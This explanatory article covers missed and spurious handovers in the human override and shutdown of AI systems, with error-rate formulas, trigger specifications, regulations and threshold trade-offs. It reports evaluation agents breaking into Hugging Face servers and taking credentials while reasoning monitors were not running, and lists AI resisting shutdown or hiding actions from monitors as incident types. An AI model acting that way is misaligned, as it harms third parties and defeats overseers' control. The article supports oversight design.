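# Missed and spurious handovers: modelling human override and shutdown of AI systems

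## What are a missed and a spurious handover?

Organisations increasingly let AI systems act without asking a person at each step. A software agent edits files and runs programs, a car steers itself along a motorway, a controller adjusts a plant. Usually a person can take over such a system, or the system can stop. A missed handover is a failure to intervene in this way when the situation calls for it, and a spurious handover is an intervention when nothing is wrong. Assessing how well the arrangement works requires estimating the probability of each failure. Both names are plain descriptions rather than established technical terms.

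### Handover, override and shutdown

A handover is the transfer of a decision or control from an AI system to a person. ISO/IEC's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from two international standards bodies, describes the ideal transfer of control as one that happens "within reasonable time, space, energy and complexity limits" and with minimal interruption to either side. In these terms, a missed handover breaks the time limit, and a spurious handover is an unjustified interruption.

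An override occurs when a person replaces or cancels what the AI system is doing, whether or not the system asked for help. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models overrides separately from agreed handovers. At each step, the model compares the expected future cost of leaving the machine in control with that of human control. When the human's advantage is small, the machine stays in control. In a middle range, the person takes over without the machine's agreement, and outside both ranges the person and the machine agree on the transfer. The lower edge of the middle range is a cost term divided by the person's propensity to override, so an alert operator steps in earlier than a tired or trusting one.

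A shutdown ends the system's activity, and either a person or an automatic mechanism can trigger it. The EU's AI Act treats override and shutdown as separate powers. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and also to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A safe state is one in which people can leave the system without it causing the harm at issue. A car that stops in the fast lane has shut down, but it is not in a safe state because it is still a hazard.

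Being able to watch a system doesn't mean being able to do any of this. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures that act before or during operation, and they borrow an older definition from management research, which describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". An alert about an anomaly prevents nothing until the person who receives it uses a control. Manheim and Homewood also warn about humans whose job is to tick a box in a process that wasn't built to respect their judgement. Such a process contains a handover at every step, but only on paper.

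### The stages of an intervention

A demand is a case in which the AI system should not be left in control. A monitor, the component that watches the system, has to detect the demand and produce a signal. A rule called the trigger then turns the signal into an alert, a handover or a shutdown. If the trigger alerts a person, called the operator, they have to notice the alert, decide what to do and do it. The system then has to stop or yield control. A missed or spurious handover can result from an error at any of these steps.

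Designers can cause both missed and spurious handovers before the system runs, by defining a demand wrongly. *Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) lists the unsafe things that a reactor operator and an AI controller can each do while control passes between them. One is monitoring the wrong conditions. If the designers leave a real danger off the list of conditions, the machine will fail to detect it every time. If they include a harmless condition, the machine will produce spurious handovers even when it works exactly as specified.

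A failed sensor can hide a demand from the monitor, and noise in the data can look like a demand; Mascherona and colleagues include both among their causal factors. The trigger adds its own errors, separate from those caused by the choice of threshold. *Diffusion-SAFE* (2025) describes a driving system that passes control the other way, from human to robot. Its main failure in simulation was that the risk score crossed the threshold only after the vehicle had entered a sharp bend, with too little time left to recover. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes how tiny fluctuations in a reading near a cut-off flip the output between a green light and a red one, which can produce spurious alerts.

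The operator can also miss a handover. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), which covers autonomous ships, warns that remote operators may misunderstand the automation's limits and miss the narrow window for retaking control. Operators also need to understand the machine's output in time. In an invented air traffic example from Larwood and colleagues, a controller cannot make sense of a machine's recommendation quickly enough, so the recommendation loses its value. After a few repeats, the controller may ignore the machine altogether. An operator can also stop a system that was running properly. Mascherona and colleagues include the case of a person who takes over when no warning condition is showing and without knowing the current state of the process.

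A handover can be missed even when the decision to make it is prompt and correct, because the decision may not take effect. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. As Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out, an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. Mascherona and colleagues cite an older failure of this kind that didn't involve AI. At the Arkansas Nuclear One plant in 2010, staff did not complete the transfer of a control rod from automatic to manual, and reactor power rose rapidly within about 40 seconds. A handover is spurious when control passes to a human who hadn't decided to take it. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), drivers of semi-autonomous vehicles describe taking control by accident when they flinched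 at the wheel or barely touched the brake.

For misses, the stages multiply. Let *d* be the chance that the monitor detects a demand, *t* the chance that the trigger then fires, *o* the chance that the operator then acts correctly and in time, and *s* the chance that the system then yields. The miss probability of the whole chain is

P(miss) = 1 − *d* × *t* × *o* × *s*

If each stage succeeds 95% of the time, the chain misses about 19% of demands. The formula assumes that the operator acts only on alerts. An operator who watches the system directly will catch some demands that the monitor missed. False alarms pass through the same chain, but a later stage can filter them out. For example, an operator may spend a few minutes on an alert and then dismiss it without stopping the system. Whether this counts as a spurious handover depends on whether the alert gave the operator the decision about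 the case. If it did, a handover took place, even if the operator let the system continue a moment later.

### Four outcomes and two denominators

In an invented example, an AI agent makes 2,000 runs in an eight-hour shift. Ten of the runs are demands, so the base rate (the share of all cases that are demands) is 0.5%. The monitor catches 90% of demands and flags 2% of the sound runs. Each alert passes the decision about that run to a single operator, who needs ten minutes per alert. If the operator gets to every alert in time, the runs divide as follows.

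| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Demand (10 runs) | Correct handover: 9 | Missed handover: 1 |
| No demand (1,990 runs) | Spurious handover: about 40 | Correctly left running: about 1,950 |

The "if" is already doing some work. About 49 alerts at ten minutes each make 490 minutes, and the shift has 480.

The miss probability is the share of demands on which the intervention does not come in time, here 1 in 10. The false-alarm probability is the share of cases without a demand in which the trigger fires, here about 40 in 1,990. Each is calculated from one row of the table, because a miss can happen only on a demand and a false alarm only without one. Dividing either count by all 2,000 runs would include runs where that error was impossible. For misses, this would give 0.05%, even though the monitor misses 10% of real problems.

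Overall accuracy does exactly this mixing. With base rate *b*, miss probability *m* and false-alarm probability *f*, it equals

accuracy = *b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

In the example, the monitor's accuracy is 98.0%. If the monitor is disconnected, it misses all ten demands and raises no false alarms, and its accuracy rises to 99.5%. Demands make up one run in 200, so the miss probability has a weight of 0.005 in the formula, and a small change in false alarms can mask almost any change in the miss probability.

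Larwood and colleagues recommend breaking accuracy down and mention precision and recall as the usual refinements. Recall, applied to alerts, is the share of demands that the monitor catches, or one minus its miss probability. Precision is the share of alerts that correspond to a real demand, called positive predictive value in medicine and in much of the work on alarms. Here it is 9 in 49, or about 18%. Operators can use precision to judge how much to trust an alert, but it depends on the monitor's surroundings as well as the monitor itself. If the number of demands halved and the monitor stayed the same, precision would drop to about 10%, while the miss and false-alarm probabilities would not change.

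A probability per case requires countable cases, such as agent runs or loan applications. Motorway driving and reactor operation are continuous, and a monitor that checks a car ten times a second produces ten "cases without a demand" a second only because someone chose that sampling rate. For continuous operation it makes more sense to count spurious handovers per hour. Demands usually remain distinct events even then, so the miss probability can still be a share of demands. If demands arrive so close together that they merge, missed handovers per hour are more usable.

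The false-alarm rate in the example can be given as a probability of 2% or as five spurious handovers an hour. The hourly figure is what matters for staffing, but it depends on how much work the agent does. If the agent made twice as many runs of the same kind, the same monitor would produce ten spurious handovers an hour, even though its false-alarm probability would still be 2%.

### Where the definitions strain

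A handover that comes after the harm counts as a miss, even if the alert sounded and the operator did everything right. It is classified the same way as a demand that nobody noticed. Measuring a miss probability therefore requires first defining how soon a handover has to happen.

This happened to OpenAI in July 2026. Starting on 11 July, AI agents being tested in the company's internal cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of servers and obtained limited private data and credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own side, as OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own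 agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. It stopped evaluation runs and quarantined the model mainly responsible, but more than a week after the break-in began.

The miss happened at more than one stage. The monitors that read the models' written reasoning did not run on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, but that estimate may be too favourable, since the company had by then improved its monitoring techniques with knowledge of the incident. An internal team had seen some of the disallowed behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not learn of its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs. The account of the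 late alert relies largely on OpenAI's own statements, because it asked the outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The incident is also hard to count. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's figure as reported by Homeland Security News Wire. It is one missed shutdown if the whole evaluation counts as a case, and about 700 if each agent's run does. A miss probability means little until someone decides which of these to count.

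An alert can also be reasonable on the information available and unneeded in hindsight. An example that did not involve AI is the first launch of Rocket Lab's Electron rocket, on 25 May 2017. Four minutes into the flight, at an altitude of 224 km, ground equipment temporarily lost contact with the rocket, and range safety officials ended the flight, as their standard procedure required. According to the company's statement, carried by SpaceNews, someone had failed to enable an error-correction setting on a contractor's equipment, which corrupted the position data the officials were using. Rocket Lab's separate telemetry showed the rocket on course for orbit.

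The officials acted correctly, but the shutdown was still spurious. Both judgements can be true if the outcome table records what was true of the system and a separate assessment covers the quality of the decision. If the table had recorded what the officials could see, it would have classed a sound flight as a demand because of a broken ground station, and the false-alarm count would have left out the fault that needed fixing. Recording what was true requires someone to find it out afterwards, which is often hard in a deployed system.

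In the most troublesome case, the situation calls for a handover but the operator is no better placed than the machine to deal with it. Igor Cherepinsky, director of autonomy programmes at the aircraft maker Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that designers who do not know how to solve a problem hand control back to a human who may "have zero chance of success". The JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard, describes a crew so disengaged by the time the autopilot disconnected that they could not recover from a fatal dive. A driver in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* feared that a car would return control to someone who had stopped paying attention to the road.

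A handover that came too late to help counts as a miss if an earlier or better-prepared one would have worked, whatever the log records. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human-machine interaction*, which uses an autonomous infusion pump in intensive care as its example, expects the machine to anticipate situations beyond its limits and to decide when to hand over, to whom, and what to hand over. If no handover could have worked, because the person lacked the time or the means to do better at any point, the demand still went unmet. A faster alert would not fix this, because the system needed a safe state it could reach without the operator.

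## What must a handover or shutdown trigger specify?

Designers have to specify eight things before anyone can build and test a handover or shutdown trigger: the monitored condition, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the deadline, the safe state, who has authority, what happens if nobody responds, and separate limits for missed and spurious triggers. The EU's AI Act and recent American proposals cover only some of them.

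### The parts of a specification

The monitored condition is what the monitor can observe, and it is rarely the same as the demand. A company may want to stop an agent that leaks customer data, but the monitor may be able to check only how much data the agent sends to outside addresses. An agent that leaks a short list of passwords gets past this check, and an agent that sends a large, harmless backup sets it off. Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. To reduce both, designers need a condition closer to the demand.

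The signal is the monitor's output, such as a risk score from 0 to 1. If it updates every 30 seconds, the trigger can act up to 30 seconds late even when the monitor makes no mistakes. The specification must also define what the trigger does when the signal stops arriving. If the trigger treats a missing signal as an alert, every network fault causes a spurious handover, but if it treats a missing signal as safe, it misses every demand that occurs while the monitor is down.

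The threshold is the value at which the trigger fires, and sometimes also how long the signal has to stay there. Requiring several high readings in a row stops the alert from switching on and off when the score is near the threshold, but it also delays real alerts. If readings come every ten seconds, waiting for three in a row adds 20 seconds. Choosing the value means weighing the consequences of missed alerts against those of spurious ones.

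The deadline is the latest time at which an intervention still helps, counted from the start of the demand. The whole chain has to fit inside it:

detection time + operator's time + stopping time ≤ deadline

Suppose an agent needs five minutes to copy a database to an outside server. If the monitor takes one minute to detect the copying and the system takes 30 seconds to stop, the operator has three and a half minutes to notice the alert and decide. An operator who needs ten minutes per alert would be too late even if the monitor detected the copying instantly. The designers then have to pause the agent while the operator decides, or have it stopped automatically.

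A trigger must specify who may stop the system, who may restart it, who may change the threshold, and whether the system may ever reject an override. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots and other AI systems that act physically, notes that human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to intervene effectively.

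The same survey explains that the safe state depends on the task, so a specification can't simply name "off". Stopping at once can be dangerous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with a person. Similarly, a software agent that stops halfway through moving records between two databases may leave both unusable, so its safe state might be the last version saved before the move.

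If nobody responds to an alert, the system can carry on, pause or stop. Carrying on causes a missed handover if the alert was real, and stopping causes a spurious shutdown if it was false. Pausing is a compromise between the two, but only if the system can pause without causing harm.

Finally, a trigger needs separate limits on misses and false alarms, because it could meet any limit on misses alone by always firing, or any limit on false alarms alone by never firing. A single target for accuracy or task success isn't enough. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* makes a similar point about robots, noting that a high average success rate can hide rare but severe failures and that a robot that refuses everything does no useful work.

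### A specification for the example agent

Suppose the invented agent with 2,000 runs per shift maintains a company's internal files, and a demand is a run in which it would delete, change or send out data that its task does not cover. A full specification could look like this, with illustrative numbers.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Monitored condition | Any command that deletes, changes or sends data outside the folders listed in the task |
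| Signal and update rate | A risk score from 0 to 1 before each such command runs; no score within two seconds counts as an alert |
| Threshold | A score of 0.8 or higher on a single command |
| Deadline | A decision before the command runs; the run pauses for up to 30 minutes, because a longer pause would block files that other runs need |
| Authority | The operator can approve the command, correct it or end the run; only the shift supervisor can stop all runs or change the threshold; the agent can do none of these |
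| Safe state | The run is over, the files are back at their last saved version, and the agent has no access to files or the network |
| No response | The system pages the supervisor after 15 minutes and puts the run into the safe state after 30 |
| Error limits | Miss probability of at most 15%; false-alarm probability of at most 1% |

The monitor in the earlier example would fail this specification because it flags 2% of sound runs, or about 40 per shift, and the limit allows about 20. If it met the limit, the operator would spend about 290 of the shift's 480 minutes on 20 false alerts and nine real ones, instead of needing 490 minutes, which is more than the whole shift.

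The miss limit applies to the whole chain, so it must allow for errors by the operator and the shutdown mechanism as well as the monitor. If the limit is 15% and the monitor catches 90% of demands, the operator and shutdown mechanism together must correctly handle at least 94.4% of the demands that reach them (0.85 ÷ 0.90). If the limit were 10%, they would have to handle all of them correctly.

Pausing the run protects the company if the operator is slow to respond, because the command waits. But every false alarm blocks files for up to half an hour, so missed handovers do less harm and spurious ones do more. No threshold can catch the agent deleting the wrong file inside a folder that its task lists, because the monitored condition doesn't cover that case and the monitor never computes a score.

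### Kinds of trigger

The example uses a risk score, but the designers could have chosen another kind of trigger. The tendencies below follow from how each kind works. The actual rates depend on the threshold and the setting.

| Trigger | Fires when | Errors it tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on an action or resource | The system exceeds a fixed amount, such as 100 deleted files | Misses harm done in small steps; if tight, stops large but legitimate jobs |
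| Model uncertainty | The model's confidence in its answer drops | Misses confident mistakes |
| Unfamiliar input | The input differs from the training data | Spurious handovers, because many new inputs are harmless |
| Detected rule violation | The monitor finds a breach of a written rule | Misses harm that no rule covers, and may fire only after the act |
| System fault | A sensor, connection or program fails | Misses bad decisions by a system in working order; fires needlessly if only the monitoring equipment is broken |
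| Operator's own judgement | A person sees something wrong | Misses demands when the person isn't watching; spurious overrides when they distrust the system |

Limits are the easiest triggers to test, because anyone can check whether the system stops at the hundredth file, but they ignore context. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* describes a gap between actions and consequences: the same command can have different physical results depending on the current state, so nobody can judge the result from the command alone. Deleting 100 files is routine in a temporary folder and a serious loss in the payroll folder. A limit that ignores the folder will either interrupt the routine deletion or allow the harmful one.

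Uncertainty triggers can respond to context, but only to the extent that the model's confidence tracks its errors, and the model may be confident in the mistakes that most need a second look. Adding a trigger for unfamiliar input catches some of these mistakes but also causes more false alarms. Fault triggers have little to do with the quality of decisions. For example, a fault in ground equipment ended the Electron rocket's first flight.

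Operator judgement is the only kind of trigger in the table that doesn't require a list of dangers in advance. It is also the hardest to specify, because it has no fixed threshold. At best, a designer can set out what the operator should watch, how often, and what they may do without asking anyone.

### Control transfer in small reactors

Mascherona and colleagues study how these choices can go wrong in small modular reactors, a relatively new type of nuclear plant. They define five levels of automation. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 2 the machine supplies alarms and trend analysis but the person decides. At level 3 the two share control, and the person can override the machine when defined "fallback triggers" appear. At level 4 the machine runs the process under constant human supervision, and the person steps in during an emergency or at the machine's request. At level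 5 the machine decides alone, and people handle only matters such as maintenance. The analysis concentrates on levels 3 and 4 because handovers during operation arise there.

The study gives three examples of fallback triggers: the plant exceeds a safety margin, the automation develops a fault, or conditions move outside those the automation was designed for. These correspond roughly to the limit, fault and unfamiliar-input triggers in the table. The study doesn't specify signals, thresholds or deadlines for them because it is meant to cover any design.

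To find the failures, Mascherona and colleagues used Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that takes each control action and looks for ways in which it could be unsafe. They considered seven actions, among them watching for fallback triggers, requesting a takeover and taking control. The unsafe versions fall into four groups:

- Absent: the machine does not request a takeover when fallback triggers are showing, or the person does not take over when the machine asks.
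- Unneeded: the person takes control back when no fallback trigger is showing.
- Late: the machine asks for a takeover only once the process has entered a critical phase that a person should be controlling, or the person delays after the triggers appear.
- Incomplete: the person starts a takeover and does not finish it, or the machine stops watching for triggers before the takeover is over.

A handover is missed if it doesn't happen or happens late. An incomplete handover can be worse, because the human and the AI system may each act as if the other is in control. The specification must therefore define when a handover is complete, and the monitor must keep running until then.

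One of the unneeded takeovers in the list happens during a critical phase that the machine is supposed to control, so the spurious handover creates a new danger. The published list has no entry for a machine that requests a takeover when nothing is wrong. A machine that misreads its fallback triggers might do this, and the full analysis may include the case, since the paper prints only part of its results. Still, the published part covers the machine's misses much more than its false alarms.

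The study is qualitative and gives no probabilities, so it cannot show whether an absent request is more common than a late one, or whether a given design is safe enough. British safety law requires plants to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which does not itself call for a number. Mascherona and colleagues propose that a probabilistic analysis can then compare the remaining risk with numerical targets, and they suggest automated reactor start-up as a first real case. For now, the list can be used to check whether a specification has left something out.

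### How rules treat the two errors

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure on high-risk systems, but it sets no threshold, deadline or error rate. It mainly addresses misses, requiring that the people who oversee a system be able to spot anomalies and be aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. It does not limit unneeded stops. Its strongest protection against false positives applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

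These duties do not apply yet. An amending law delayed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that the amendment took effect in July.

In the United States, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI developers to keep the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users and shut it down. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. In his draft of 13 July, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include:

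- unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor;
- pursuit of a goal that the developer or operator did not intend.

Some of these define a demand too late, because an order that follows ten deaths cannot prevent them. Others define it too broadly. Read literally, the pursuit of an unintended goal could include an agent that misunderstands a request and tidies the wrong folder. The draft also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lawyers could dispute whether this exclusion covers the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal evaluation but reached another company's live systems.

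The draft has some protection against spurious shutdowns. An order must be proportionate, and when writing the rules, the Secretary must consider partial measures, such as slowing a model down, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. A company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the Secretary then has five days to answer. The order stays in force in the meantime, so a mistaken shutdown could last a week before the company hears back. A company that disobeys an order faces penalties of up to $20 million a day, but the draft offers no compensation for a mistaken order.

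The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin wrote in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that there were signs kill-switch rules might attract large majorities in both parties, but that this was less clear than the support for some other measures. Overriding a presidential veto would require two-thirds of each chamber.

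California is considering a similar power. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown, according to CBS News's *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). On 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order that revived the idea but did not make it mandatory. The order gave state agencies until 16 November to report on whether a kill switch is feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). It also asked for proposals for an independent organisation to keep checking that the switch works, according to Random Lengths News's *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

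The agencies recommend letting the state halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could then act before any incident, which the emergency power in Lieu's draft does not allow. Requiring compelling evidence guards against spurious orders but will probably delay some necessary ones. Officials would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and lift the order once the danger passes. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that the state would step in only when the company cannot or will not act, and that the agencies admit it is hard to disable models already running on independent outside servers.

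Independent tests of the switch would cover the last stage of an intervention, when the system has to stop, but not whether anyone notices a demand in time. Failing to notice in time was a large part of OpenAI's failure in July. The report would also cut the time for reporting dangerous incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, or 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe, but a company can report only the incidents it has noticed. The recommendations need legislation to become binding, and lawmakers can introduce new bills from 7 December, according to Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

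Vehicle regulations are more exact, partly because engineers can stage a handover request on a test track. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers cars that drive themselves within a motorway lane. When such a car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a "transition demand", a request for the driver to take over. The request must escalate within four seconds. If the driver does not respond, the car must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. A severe fault allows it to start the manoeuvre at once.

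For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the request has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never reacts. An amendment in force since 2023 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h. At that speed the car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 metres more to stop at 4 m/s², the strongest braking the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. The request therefore has to come more than half a kilometre before the event.

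These provisions limit missed handovers. Regulation 157 also guards against one kind of spurious handover, accidental overrides such as those by the drivers who flinched. A driver's push on the steering wheel must exceed a threshold meant to prevent them. But the regulation doesn't limit how often a car may request an unnecessary handover.

The US standard on automatic emergency braking, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, includes tests for both missed and spurious interventions, although here the machine intervenes on the driver rather than the reverse. In the braking tests, a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph. It must also avoid pedestrian dummies in daylight and darkness. In the false-activation tests, the car drives over a steel plate and between two parked cars, and the system must not add braking of 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity)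 or more. The US road safety regulator issued the standard in 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. An industry group challenged it in court in January 2025.

Even this standard sets no acceptable rate for either error. The false-activation tests cover only two situations, and a car that brakes for no reason under one motorway bridge in a thousand could pass both.

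## How does a trigger's threshold trade missed against spurious handovers?

Moving a trigger's threshold reduces either missed or spurious handovers and increases the other. Once designers set a limit on one error, they can only reduce the other below a certain rate by improving the monitor. The best threshold depends on how bad each error is and how rare demands are.

### Two overlapping distributions

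Signal detection theory describes this trade for a single monitor. Suppose the monitor gives every run a risk score. Demands score higher than sound runs on average, but some sound runs score higher than some demands. At any threshold, the sound runs above it are false alarms and the demands below it are misses.

The usual simplification is that the scores in both groups follow normal distributions (bell curves) with the same spread. A single number, d′ ("d-prime"), then describes how well the monitor separates the groups. It is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, and it follows from the miss probability *m* and the false-alarm probability *f* at any one threshold:

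d′ = *z*(1 − *m*) + *z*(1 − *f*)

Here *z*(*p*) is defined so that a normally distributed score has probability *p* of falling below the point *z*(*p*) standard deviations above its average. The example monitor misses 10% of demands, so its threshold lies 1.28 standard deviations below the average score for demands. It flags 2% of sound runs, so the threshold lies 2.05 standard deviations above the average score for sound runs. Its d′ is the sum of these distances, about 3.3.

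The position of the threshold is called the criterion, and researchers often measure it from the midpoint between the two averages. In the example it is 0.39 standard deviations above the midpoint, so the trigger leans towards leaving the agent alone. If the bell curves are a fair description, the same monitor could also reach these error rates:

| False-alarm probability | Miss probability | False alerts per shift | Demands missed per shift |
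|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 199 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 4.5% | 100 | 0.5 |
| 2% (current threshold) | 10% | 40 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 15.6% | 20 | 1.6 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 2 | 4.0 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of demands caught against the share of sound runs flagged, for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the trigger along this curve. A better monitor has a higher curve, meaning it catches more demands for the same share of sound runs flagged.

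The specification for the example agent allows a false-alarm probability of 1% and a miss probability of 15% for the whole chain. This monitor cannot meet both limits at any threshold, because at 1% false alarms it misses 15.6% of demands even if the operator makes no mistakes. The designers must relax a limit, add a second monitor, or replace this one with a monitor whose d′ is about 3.6, which would miss 10% of demands at the same false-alarm probability.

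These figures assume that scores for demands and sound runs are equally spread, which may not be true of real scores. Suppose the spread is one and a half times as wide for demands as for sound runs, and the monitor's measured error rates are still 10% and 2%. At a false-alarm probability of 0.1%, it would then miss about 28% of demands instead of 40%. One measured pair of error rates therefore doesn't determine the whole curve. Designers have to measure the monitor near the threshold they plan to use, which takes a lot of data at very low false-alarm rates.

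### What the costs imply

The curve shows which pairs of error rates are possible, but choosing between them requires a view of how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the current run is a demand, c_F the cost of a spurious handover and c_M the cost of a missed one. Assume a perfect responder, meaning an operator who puts every demand right in time and lets every sound run continue. Leaving the agent in control then has an expected cost of *p* × c_M, and handing over has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_F. Handing over is cheaper when

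*p* > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a missed handover is 100 times as bad as a spurious one, the trigger should fire whenever the probability of a demand exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. Even a run that is 98% likely to be sound should therefore go to the operator. The rule changes if the operator makes mistakes or if the system can also stop itself.

With these losses per error, the example monitor does best at a threshold where it flags about 3% of sound runs and misses about 7% of demands. The total loss from errors in a shift is then about 133 units, compared with 140 at the current threshold and 176 at a false-alarm probability of 1%. Without a monitor, the loss would be 1,990 units if every run were handed over and 1,000 if none were. A typical run has a 0.5% chance of being a demand, below the 1% needed to justify a handover.

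The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from an existing threshold how much worse a missed handover is assumed to be than a spurious one. The example monitor's current threshold is the best one if a missed handover is about 55 times as bad as a spurious one. A threshold that flags only 1% of sound runs would be best if the ratio were about 22. Someone who halves the false-alarm limit to 1% is therefore treating a missed handover as less than half as bad as before, relative to a spurious one, perhaps without meaning to.

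*Diffusion-SAFE*, the driving system that takes control from a human, predicts 15 possible continuations of the person's driving and intervenes when more than half of them leave the safe part of the track. Under the cost rule, this 50% threshold is right only if an unnecessary intervention is as bad as a missed one. Performance was similar for thresholds between 40% and 60%, but a threshold of 1% would need a finer estimate of risk. With 15 predictions, the smallest nonzero risk the system can report is about 7%, and if the true risk were 5%, all 15 predictions would be safe 46% of the time. The reported success rate of 93% in simulation doesn't show whether the threshold is too high, because it counts only the handovers that the system triggered.

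The cost rule is closely related to one that the computer scientist C. K. Chow developed for character-recognition machines in the 1950s. Under Chow's rule, a machine rejects a character, leaving it for other handling such as manual inspection, when its best guess is too likely to be wrong. Each rejection has the same cost, whether or not the guess was right. If every handover similarly costs the operator's time *h*, the trigger should fire when *p* exceeds *h* / c_M. For costs of 1 and 100, this threshold is 1%, almost the same as before. The rules differ more when the costs are similar. If a handover costs as much as a miss, Chow's rule never hands over, while the earlier rule hands over when *p* exceeds 50%.

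### When the probabilities are wrong

Both rules depend on the monitor being calibrated. For example, about 1% of the runs to which it gives a 1% chance of being a demand should really be demands. Suppose the example monitor understates the risk, and runs it marks as 1% really have a 5% chance of being demands. A trigger set at 1% would then miss about 17% of demands instead of 7%, and the loss from errors would be about 185 units per shift instead of 133. The designers would in effect be treating a miss as only 19 times as bad as a spurious handover.

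If the monitor still ranks the runs in the right order, the curve hasn't changed, and the designers only need to move the threshold to fix the problem. But if the monitor gives some of the worst runs its lowest scores, no threshold can catch those runs without flagging nearly everything.

Calibration is also hard to check at such low probabilities. If a calibrated monitor marks 1,000 runs as 1%, those runs should include about ten demands, give or take three, so the designers would need hundreds of such runs to distinguish 1% from 2% with any confidence. Even a monitor that passes this check may become miscalibrated when the agent gets a new kind of work in which demands are rarer or more common.

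Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *E-valuator* that calibration alone doesn't limit false alarms either. If the base rate of demands is 0.5%, a monitor that gives every run a 0.5% chance of being a demand is perfectly calibrated. But its scores don't distinguish one run from another, so a trigger set at 0.4% would flag all of them.

### Rare demands

When demands are rare, most alerts can be false even if the monitor is good. With base rate *b*, the share of alerts that are real is:

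positive predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The effect is easier to see in odds. The example monitor flags 90% of demands and 2% of sound runs, so an alert multiplies the odds of a demand by 45. That is strong evidence, but the odds start at 1 to 199, so an alert raises them only to 45 to 199, or the same probability of about 18% as before. With the same monitor, 83% of alerts would be real at a base rate of 10%, and fewer than one in 200 would be real at a base rate of 0.01%.

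Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, argued that perfect detection is hard to achieve and car collisions are so rare that even a sensitive warning system can give mostly false alarms. Better sensors help, but the rarer the event, the lower the false-alarm rate has to be before a driver can expect a warning to be real.

Raising the threshold makes each alert more likely to be real but causes more misses. For half of the example monitor's alerts to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 0.4% of sound runs, and it would then miss about a quarter of demands. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a spurious handover, that threshold would be too high, and at the best threshold only about 13% of alerts are real. A low positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real) therefore does not prove that the threshold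 is too low.

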